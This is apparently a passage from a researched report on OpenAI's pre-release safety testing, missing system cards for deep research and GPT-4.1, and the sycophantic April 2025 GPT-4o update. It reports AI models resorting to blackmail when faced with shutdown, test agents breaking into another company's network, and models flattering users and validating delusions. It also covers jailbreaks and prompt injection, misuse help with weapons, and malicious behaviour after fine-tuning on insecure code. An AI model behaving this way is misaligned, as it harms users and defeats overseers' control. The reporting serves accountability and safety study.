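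OpenAI also did a form of worst-case fine-tuning that summer. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, it fine-tuned the model to see whether an attacker could bring it to the high level in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Outside assessors reviewed the methods over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the fine-tuning process in response. OpenAI could evidently run the kind of test that Adler wanted, and it had a particular reason to do so for gpt-oss because it could not control how people retrained the model after release.

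By June 2026, METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). For that model at least, OpenAI had addressed the complaint that evaluators saw only unfinished versions. But some tests in 2026 were still short. SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, according to miclchen.

OpenAI reviewed evaluators' statements about this testing before they were published. METR signs confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it had the final say over what its system cards include. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, wrote that the material removed from the GPT-5 report included details of the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and that none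 of the redactions affected the conclusions. METR's *Evaluation reports* page says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one possible source of bias.

The limitations that evaluators reported are still stronger evidence than their praise, because OpenAI had little reason to want the limitations published. METR's statement that it could not set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities is therefore among the best evidence in this case. It independently confirms the central worry of the newspaper's anonymous sources.

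### Complaints of haste in 2026

The argument about speed returned in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's network. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reported in August that staff had failed for weeks to notice the agents' misbehaviour. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, blamed haste at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins of its own, saying the companies were "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well".

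Toner had left OpenAI almost three years earlier, so she was giving an expert's judgement, not a first-hand account. In July, more than 1,000 people working at the top AI companies signed a letter, endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, asking the US government to find a way to slow the technology if progress became too rapid. As the Inquirer describes it, the letter concerned the pace of development across the industry and did not allege that anyone had cut a particular test short.

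The 2026 break-in exposed a weakness in OpenAI's earlier defence of automation. Automated tests save time only if someone monitors them as they run, and security experts told the Inquirer that closer monitoring was among the basic precautions that could have given an earlier warning. OpenAI told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), that its directors' safety committee was overseeing a thorough review with outside advisers and that it would publish a technical report. In August it also delayed the release of a new model, Astra, out of concern that hackers could use it to overwhelm defenders, but only after two weeks of public criticism. Testers in 2025 had described the company as unwilling to wait.

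## Deep research and GPT-4.1: releases without a safety report

The public knows what METR and Apollo Research found in o3 largely because OpenAI published a system card on the day it released the model. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had released two products without a card at launch. In February it gave paying users deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, and published the card 23 days later. In April it released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, and said it would not publish a card.

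Nobody disputes either event. OpenAI's website gives the release dates of deep research and its system card, and a spokesperson confirmed the decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1. People disagree about whether OpenAI owed the public a report in either case, and whether it had also left out tests.

### How often OpenAI published on time

The table covers OpenAI's main language models and agents from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. It leaves out image and video generators and most smaller variants.

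| Release | Release date | System card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 | None | – |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | 0 |
| Operator | January 23, 2025 | January 23, 2025 | 0 |
| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 0 |
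| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | November 12, 2025 (addendum) | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | December 11, 2025 (addendum) | 0 |

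OpenAI published a card on release day for 11 of these 15 releases, so deep research and GPT-4.1 were exceptions, but not the only ones. GPT-4o's card took almost three months. GPT-4 Turbo never got one, although OpenAI released it less than four months after signing the White House commitments. In OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company listed cards it had published since signing, and GPT-4 Turbo is not among them. (The list is incomplete, because it also leaves out o3-mini.)

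OpenAI had already released GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of an existing model, without a report, which weakens the charge that it abandoned a firm rule in April 2025. But between September 2024 and the release of GPT-4.1, it published a report on release day for every model in the table except deep research, so developers had good reason to expect one for GPT-4.1.

### Deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on February 2, 2025, for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. The agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading, then writes a report that answers the user's question. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so customers were using that version ten weeks before OpenAI released o3 itself.

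Deep research was a large advance by OpenAI's own figures. *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. The best earlier result in its comparison was 13.0%, by o3-mini, though deep research had the advantage of web access and a tool for running code.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed to that jump and said he was sad that there was no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *We're in Deep Research* and called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of OpenAI's commitments at the White House and at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI had described the Seoul commitments as a call to share information about how companies reduce the risks of their frontier models.

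The day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying it had carried out safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews on the version of o3 behind deep research, and had rated it medium risk. It said it had also tested the risks that came with browsing, and it promised to publish a system card when it widened access to the cheaper Plus plan.

OpenAI kept that promise by publishing the card on February 25. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted the same day that Plus users, who paid $20 a month, were getting deep research. Neither this card nor GPT-4o's late card missed a deadline, because the White House text set none.

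Deep research was first available only to Pro users, who were limited to 100 queries a month, and OpenAI said it was monitoring them closely. The company could argue that such a small release did not need a full report. But price kept other people out, which is not a safety check, and on February 5 OpenAI extended access to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, still without publishing a system card.

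The card's contents make the delay look worse. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the agent medium in all four risk categories, including the company's first medium rating for cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI already considered its models close to a high rating, which would have blocked the release. For three weeks, OpenAI had published the least safety information about the product it considered closest to its limits.

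Although OpenAI launched deep research to Pro users without a safety report, it wrote that it had tested the product beforehand, and its note of February 3 is consistent with that. It also wrote that it had used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks", so the system card covers testing from both periods without separating them.

This matters for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page in the hope that an AI agent reading the page will obey them. In OpenAI's tests, the most successful attack worked 18.5% of the time before the company added safeguards, and no attack worked more than 2.6% of the time afterwards. A Pro user could not have learned either figure in early February, and even the card doesn't show whether the first customers had all of these protections. The same is true of a case where a red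 teamer used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator's ability to control a web browser. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on launch day, without repeating the earlier delay.

### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on April 14, 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), Shaokyi Amdo, a spokesperson, said the company would not publish a separate system card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model".

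Whether that excused OpenAI under the White House commitments depends on what "current industry frontier" means, which is unsettled. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, OpenAI had committed to publish a report on GPT-4.1. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, OpenAI had committed to publish one only if GPT-4.1 beat the best models of April 2025.

GPT-4.1 trailed some rival models even in programming, its strongest subject. It completed 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* pointed out that OpenAI's comparison left out Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly reached 70%. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* also placed GPT-4.1 behind Google's and Anthropic's models in coding.

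"Current" more naturally refers to a frontier that moves as models improve, and a fixed frontier would eventually require a full report on almost any new model, however modest. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien also found it notable, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. The text therefore supports OpenAI's argument well.

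Under this moving definition, a company that always trails the leader would never have to report on anything. The second version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, from September 2023, avoids this by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one. OpenAI had signed the first version, from July. Its own results suggest that GPT-4.1 would probably have been exempt from the September version too.

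| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Hard instructions (OpenAI's internal test) | 49.1% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% |

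These figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. All four older models had system cards. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table and beat all four at fixing software, but the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini did far better in mathematics and clearly better in science. OpenAI's text gives GPT-4.1 a lead of 26.6 points over GPT-4.5 on the software test, but its table gives 16.6. GPT-4.1 was OpenAI's best model for one important kind of work, but not its most powerful overall.

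OpenAI had raised deep research's autonomy risk rating to medium specifically because of its performance on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while it had rated GPT-4.5 low. GPT-4.1 scored well above GPT-4.5 on the same test, so the 2023 framework might have put it at medium as well. OpenAI could still have released it with that rating, but developers building agents would have had reason to want to know the rating.

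### The card for GPT-4.5

The best argument against OpenAI's explanation is that it had published a safety report for GPT-4.5 less than seven weeks earlier. OpenAI (2025) released the *GPT-4.5 System Card* on the same day as the model in February, and wrote in it that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". In April, OpenAI gave that same description of GPT-4.1 as its reason for not publishing a report.

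In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI rated the model medium risk overall and reported that it solved 53% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 2% of professional-level ones. METR, which had a week of access to an earlier checkpoint, estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about half an hour. Apollo Research judged the risk of scheming lower than for o1. OpenAI also disclosed that it had relied on test questions from earlier red teaming and that people had not red-teamed the new model directly. On one set of those questions, built to be hard, GPT-4.5 gave safe answers only 51% of the time.

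OpenAI had a fair reason to treat the two models differently. GPT-4.5 was its largest language model yet, and the 2023 framework required new evaluations whenever effective computing power more than doubled, so OpenAI would have had a full set of results ready to publish. GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model, and OpenAI may have had less to report. But OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service within three months because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key capabilities. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 as OpenAI advised were then using a model with no safety report, although GPT-4.5 had a detailed one.

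### Release through the programming interface

OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build its models into their own products. Amdo's quoted explanation did not rely on this, and it would have been a weak excuse, because the White House commitments cover significant "public releases" and make no exception for an API, which any paying developer can use. Customers of a bank or law firm may end up talking to the model without ever having opened an OpenAI account.

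API customers arguably need a safety report more than ChatGPT users do, because they write the model's instructions and decide what it may do. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as considerably better at powering agents that act on a user's behalf. A developer deciding how much freedom to give such an agent would want to know how easily a stranger could get it to ignore its instructions.

The restriction lasted only a month. In May 2025 OpenAI put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave the mini version to free users as well. It again defended the missing card, with a slightly different argument. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company said the model "doesn’t introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model". That is a reason to expect few new kinds of risk, but it doesn't show whether the model handles existing risks better or worse than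 its predecessor.

### Whether the tests were missing too

The day after launching deep research, OpenAI told the public that it had tested the product and how it had rated the risk. It offered nothing comparable for GPT-4.1. The launch post reports results on academic knowledge, coding, following instructions, long documents, images and software tool use, but not on safety.

When CyberScoop asked for clarification, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the 2023 commitments and the company's new Preparedness Framework. The framework applies to releases that have a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks an existing safeguards report does not cover. OpenAI published it on April 15, the day after releasing GPT-4.1, so it is an odd justification for the decision. The quoted passage also concerns which models need evaluating and doesn't address which evaluations OpenAI should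 publish. Under that passage, OpenAI may have judged the full set of tests unnecessary.

OpenAI ran some safety tests on GPT-4.1 at some point, since it later wrote that it had published the model's weakness to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It is not known whether OpenAI had those results by April 14, and no source has established that it skipped the tests for biological or cyber risks. Even a short system card would have answered both questions, which is a good reason to publish one.

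### What outsiders found

SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI systems, ran one of the first independent tests of GPT-4.1. Its researchers reused a prompt from their work with GPT-4o that set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules. Across more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

The researchers then added OpenAI's prompting advice for the new model to the old prompt. This did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Writing a new prompt from scratch worked better but took four to five hours. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, said the model was great at specific tasks but it was "very hard" to spell out everything it must not do. OpenAI had warned developers at launch that GPT-4.1 could take instructions more literally.

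SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such faults, and its test partly measured how badly an old prompt suited a new model. The test was still realistic, because OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o and many businesses would have switched models without rewriting their prompts. A system card like GPT-4.5's would have covered the closely related question of how often the model followed a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. In OpenAI's testing, GPT-4.5 did so 76% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

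The researcher Owain Evans and his team reported a different weakness. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, it sometimes behaved maliciously, for example by trying to trick users into revealing their passwords. It did not do this after training on secure code. Their result concerns a fine-tuned model, not the one OpenAI sold, but developers do fine-tune models.

The most extensive outside evidence came from Anthropic, a competitor. In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results reflect the models themselves more than the finished products.

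*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarizes Anthropic's half of the exercise, describes three methods. In one, AI agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models in unusual situations. In another, an investigator agent audited each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns each. In the third, Anthropic's researchers built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could do harm, such as by leaking documents or blackmailing someone.

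Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini "much more willing than Claude models or o3" to cooperate with simulated misuse. The three models gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 also stood out for validating the delusions of simulated users after some initial pushback.

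OpenAI's half of the exercise supports the finding about jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) asked the models 60 questions on forbidden subjects, each in about 20 disguised forms. Its two models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were clearly easier to fool than o3 and o4-mini. Rephrasing a harmful request as a question about how people did it in the past often worked. The automated grader made many mistakes, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff still considered the pattern "extremely clear".

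These tests were deliberately artificial. Anthropic relied heavily on its own Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which may have introduced bias, and its summary gives no overall rate of harmful answers for GPT-4.1. A model that is willing to discuss biological weapons also may not be able to give an amateur useful help. GPT-4.1 was weaker in science than o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had already released, so it is unlikely to have added much to the most serious dangers.

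GPT-4.1 was not unusually unsafe. GPT-4o, which had a system card, was also vulnerable to jailbreaks and misuse. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models that faced being shut down in a fictional company. GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80% of 100 trials, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4 and 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noted that Anthropic had deliberately built the scenarios to leave the models no ethical way to reach their goals. A safety report would not by itself have made GPT-4.1 safer, but developers could have learned from it in April some of what they learned from SplxAI weeks later and from OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

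### The safety evaluations hub

OpenAI offered a partial remedy on May 14, 2025, when it opened a web page called the Safety evaluations hub. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, reported that OpenAI would share test scores on an "ongoing basis" and update the page when it released major model updates. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes tests for jailbreaks, for factual errors, for whether a model refuses requests for harmful content, and for whether it gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's.

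Unlike a system card, which describes a model at launch, the hub can be updated when the company changes the model. It also lets developers compare models on the same tests. For GPT-4.1, it provided at least the jailbreak results that the missing system card would have contained.

But the hub answered only part of the complaint. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that OpenAI said it was sharing only "a subset" of its results. None of the four groups covered the Preparedness categories, so the hub did not show whether GPT-4.1 helped with hacking or biological weapons. They also did not include what METR and Apollo contributed to GPT-4.5's card, or an overall judgement by the Safety Advisory Group. The hub opened a month after GPT-4.1 went on sale, when developers had already begun building on the model.

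OpenAI later found a better way to handle models that improve on an earlier one without replacing it at the frontier. When it released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it published a short addendum to GPT-5's card for each on the same day. By November 2026, when the law required some disclosure, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site listed addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and even for an October update to GPT-6 Luna.

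## The April 2025 GPT-4o update released despite testers' doubts

Ten days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used by default. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within a week. Some OpenAI staff had sensed before the launch that something was wrong with it.

OpenAI published the main facts itself, so they don't depend on anonymous sources. It posted a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering its users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right. In the first post, OpenAI blamed training that relied too much on short-term feedback, and did not mention that anyone had doubts. In the second, it admitted, against its own interest, that it had overruled its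 testers. Willison (2025) had called the first post "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good postmortem on a service outage.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later added details that OpenAI had left out. It draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and some anonymously.

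### The checks before launch

For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Employees called the eventual winner HH. Four parts of OpenAI's review applied to this kind of update.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
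| Hands-on checks by staff | How the model feels in conversation, and whether it fits OpenAI's stated values | Some testers worried about its tone and style, and some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model helps malicious users, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |

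OpenAI mostly runs its catastrophic-risk tests and red teaming on models that might be at the frontier. It did not say that it had run either on this update.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they were poorly suited to finding sycophancy because they mostly tested how a model responds when someone with bad intentions asks for help. A sycophantic model can also harm well-meaning users. OpenAI was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but it had used them more to track its progress than to block launches.

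OpenAI's public Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the review specifically measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some AI experts were astounded by the lack of a sycophancy test, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

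### What the testers noticed

The "expert testers" were OpenAI's own staff. The company described them as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and rely partly on judgement and taste. Their sessions, informally called "vibe checks", are meant to catch problems that automated tests and user trials miss. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check on HH.

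OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Employees who spoke to the New York Times remembered a more specific warning. A team member said that HH felt off, and the reporters wrote that it tried too hard to prolong conversations and gave users exaggerated approval. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

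Both accounts can be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a finding of the formal check. OpenAI also conceded that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Still, the warning was probably more specific than OpenAI's wording suggests.

In March, a month before the update, Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several of his lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails "got it on our radar" as a new kind of behaviour. The leadership therefore knew about troubling conversations before the update, though it may not yet have connected them with flattery.

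OpenAI described the decision as a choice between favourable test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company released the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters said who made the final decision. VentureBeat's headline, *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025), fairly describes what the company admitted.

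The decision had some justification. Only some testers had objected, they couldn't point to a failed test, and OpenAI could reverse the update within days if it went badly. A company that always put vague doubts ahead of its data would also hold back many good updates. But the user trial was weak evidence that the update wasn't sycophantic. People tend to like flattery, so OpenAI couldn't tell from a good result whether the update was better or just more flattering.

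The same problem applies to return visits. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This was a reason to be careful about treating frequent visits as a sign of a healthy product, though it doesn't prove that heavy use did the harm, because lonely people may use a chatbot more.

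### Why the training produced flattery

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. It first shows the model examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

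For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If the primary signal makes up 60% of the score and user ratings 40%, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without any change in how each answer scores on either signal.

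Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general fault as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without improving the responses. This fault explains why the user trial failed as a safeguard. Thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model, and the trial then used thumbs-up ratings to judge it, so an error introduced in training was likely to appear as a good result in the trial.

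OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The reporters gave a simpler but consistent account of the internal inquiry, in which staff found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

### Four days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day, when Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a more worrying case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness,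 and ChatGPT supplied them.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI told users that the earlier version had "more balanced behavior". It was more balanced than the update it replaced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, from late March and called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, but it did adjust GG's system prompt.

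The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters did not attribute these cases to HH, the April update, which was available for only a few days. The earlier version, GG, is more relevant to explaining harm that built up over weeks. Adam Raine, whose family later sued OpenAI, died two weeks before HH came out but after GG was released.

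OpenAI conceded that the update's behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare bad effect could have reached many people.

Nobody has shown that the launch broke one of OpenAI's rules. The Preparedness Framework covered catastrophic risks, and a rewrite ten days earlier had removed its persuasion category. The White House commitments concerned major releases. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy but did not forbid OpenAI to launch a model that fell short. The case also differs from the allegation that OpenAI skipped or rushed a review, because staff ran the checks they normally ran for such an update. They lacked a needed test for sycophancy, and when the hands-on check partly made up for that, the company gave more weight to its quantitative results.

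### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise in the May post was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which is almost exactly what it had failed to do in April.

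OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its other evaluations and user trials, and give hands-on testing more weight. It planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release. It also said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. It wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

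When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it kept its promise to measure sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, so it does not show how HH would have scored.

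OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that this was a large short-term improvement but argues that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people in ways they don't notice. The worry is reasonable, since the April failure also began with a reward that turned out to measure the wrong thing, but it is a prediction that the GPT-5 scores neither confirm nor refute.

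In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the update had cut responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. By November, OpenAI had expanded its standard pre-release tests to cover emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania in users. These additions fill much of the gap in testing that the April update had exposed. However, OpenAI gave no sycophancy score in the system cards for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.3 Instant, so outsiders could not compare sycophancy across successive default models.

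### Whether bad results stopped launches

OpenAI's record on blocking launches is harder to judge, because system cards describe models that the company released. If OpenAI held back a model over its personality, the public might never hear of it.

Two of the cards show OpenAI releasing models that had done worse than their predecessors on sensitive subjects. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both models did slightly worse on the company's offline test of emotional reliance. Early results from real users suggested an improvement for the Thinking model and, with low confidence, a decline for the Instant model, which still did better than the August version.

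GPT-5.3 Instant, from March 2026, is a closer parallel to April 2025. It did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, both in the standard test and in a new kind of test that simulates long conversations. OpenAI released it after a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and said it would look into why the two kinds of evidence disagreed. Figures in *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) give the size of the drop on the standard test. GPT-5.2 Instant gave acceptable answers 93.6% of the time, GPT-5.3 Instant 88.4% and GPT-5.5 Instant 87.8%. (OpenAI built the test from unusually difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.)

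OpenAI again gave favourable evidence from users more weight than a warning from another source. But the 2025 trial measured whether people liked the model, while in 2026 OpenAI looked for harmful answers. It had also never promised to block a model over every decline in a score. The release of GPT-5.3 Instant therefore didn't clearly break the May promise, but it shows how much discretion the promise left. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant two months later, it wrote that it still planned to investigate the disagreement between its tests and its trials.

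OpenAI has a better record on announcing updates. When it changed ChatGPT's default model in August 2026, it published a separate safety report, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), on the same day. There is less evidence that it has users test updates in advance. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on the model before its release, but these were selected partners with work to do, not ordinary ChatGPT users who volunteered for a trial.

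### The pull of popularity

OpenAI still had a commercial reason to prefer an agreeable model. Many users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the Slack message. He said that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that return visits, the measure that had favoured HH in April, remained a target, but not that OpenAI weakened a safety check.

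OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but kept it available until February 13, 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at that point.

Newer models still flatter people. *FIGS* (2026), a study of eight models from different companies, used 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy over several exchanges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them under an ordinary system prompt, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. Of the failures the researchers cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so testing only a single reply would miss most of them.

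When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its failure rate fell to 3.1%, but it rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in 110 other scenarios, where some validation was appropriate. A developer who tests only for flattery could produce a model that is needlessly harsh to someone in distress. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep human testers in the process, because they can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for yet.

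In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena that covered sycophancy among many other subjects. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) described the subpoena as a request for information, not an accusation, and OpenAI said it was cooperating. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states that sued in October allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people lead the industry.

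The update is weak evidence that OpenAI deliberately engineered the model to flatter users, since OpenAI traced the flattery to a training error and removed the update within days. It is much better evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI's own specialists had told the company that the model felt wrong, and waiting to find out why would only have delayed a routine update.

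## How the Preparedness Framework was rewritten in April 2025

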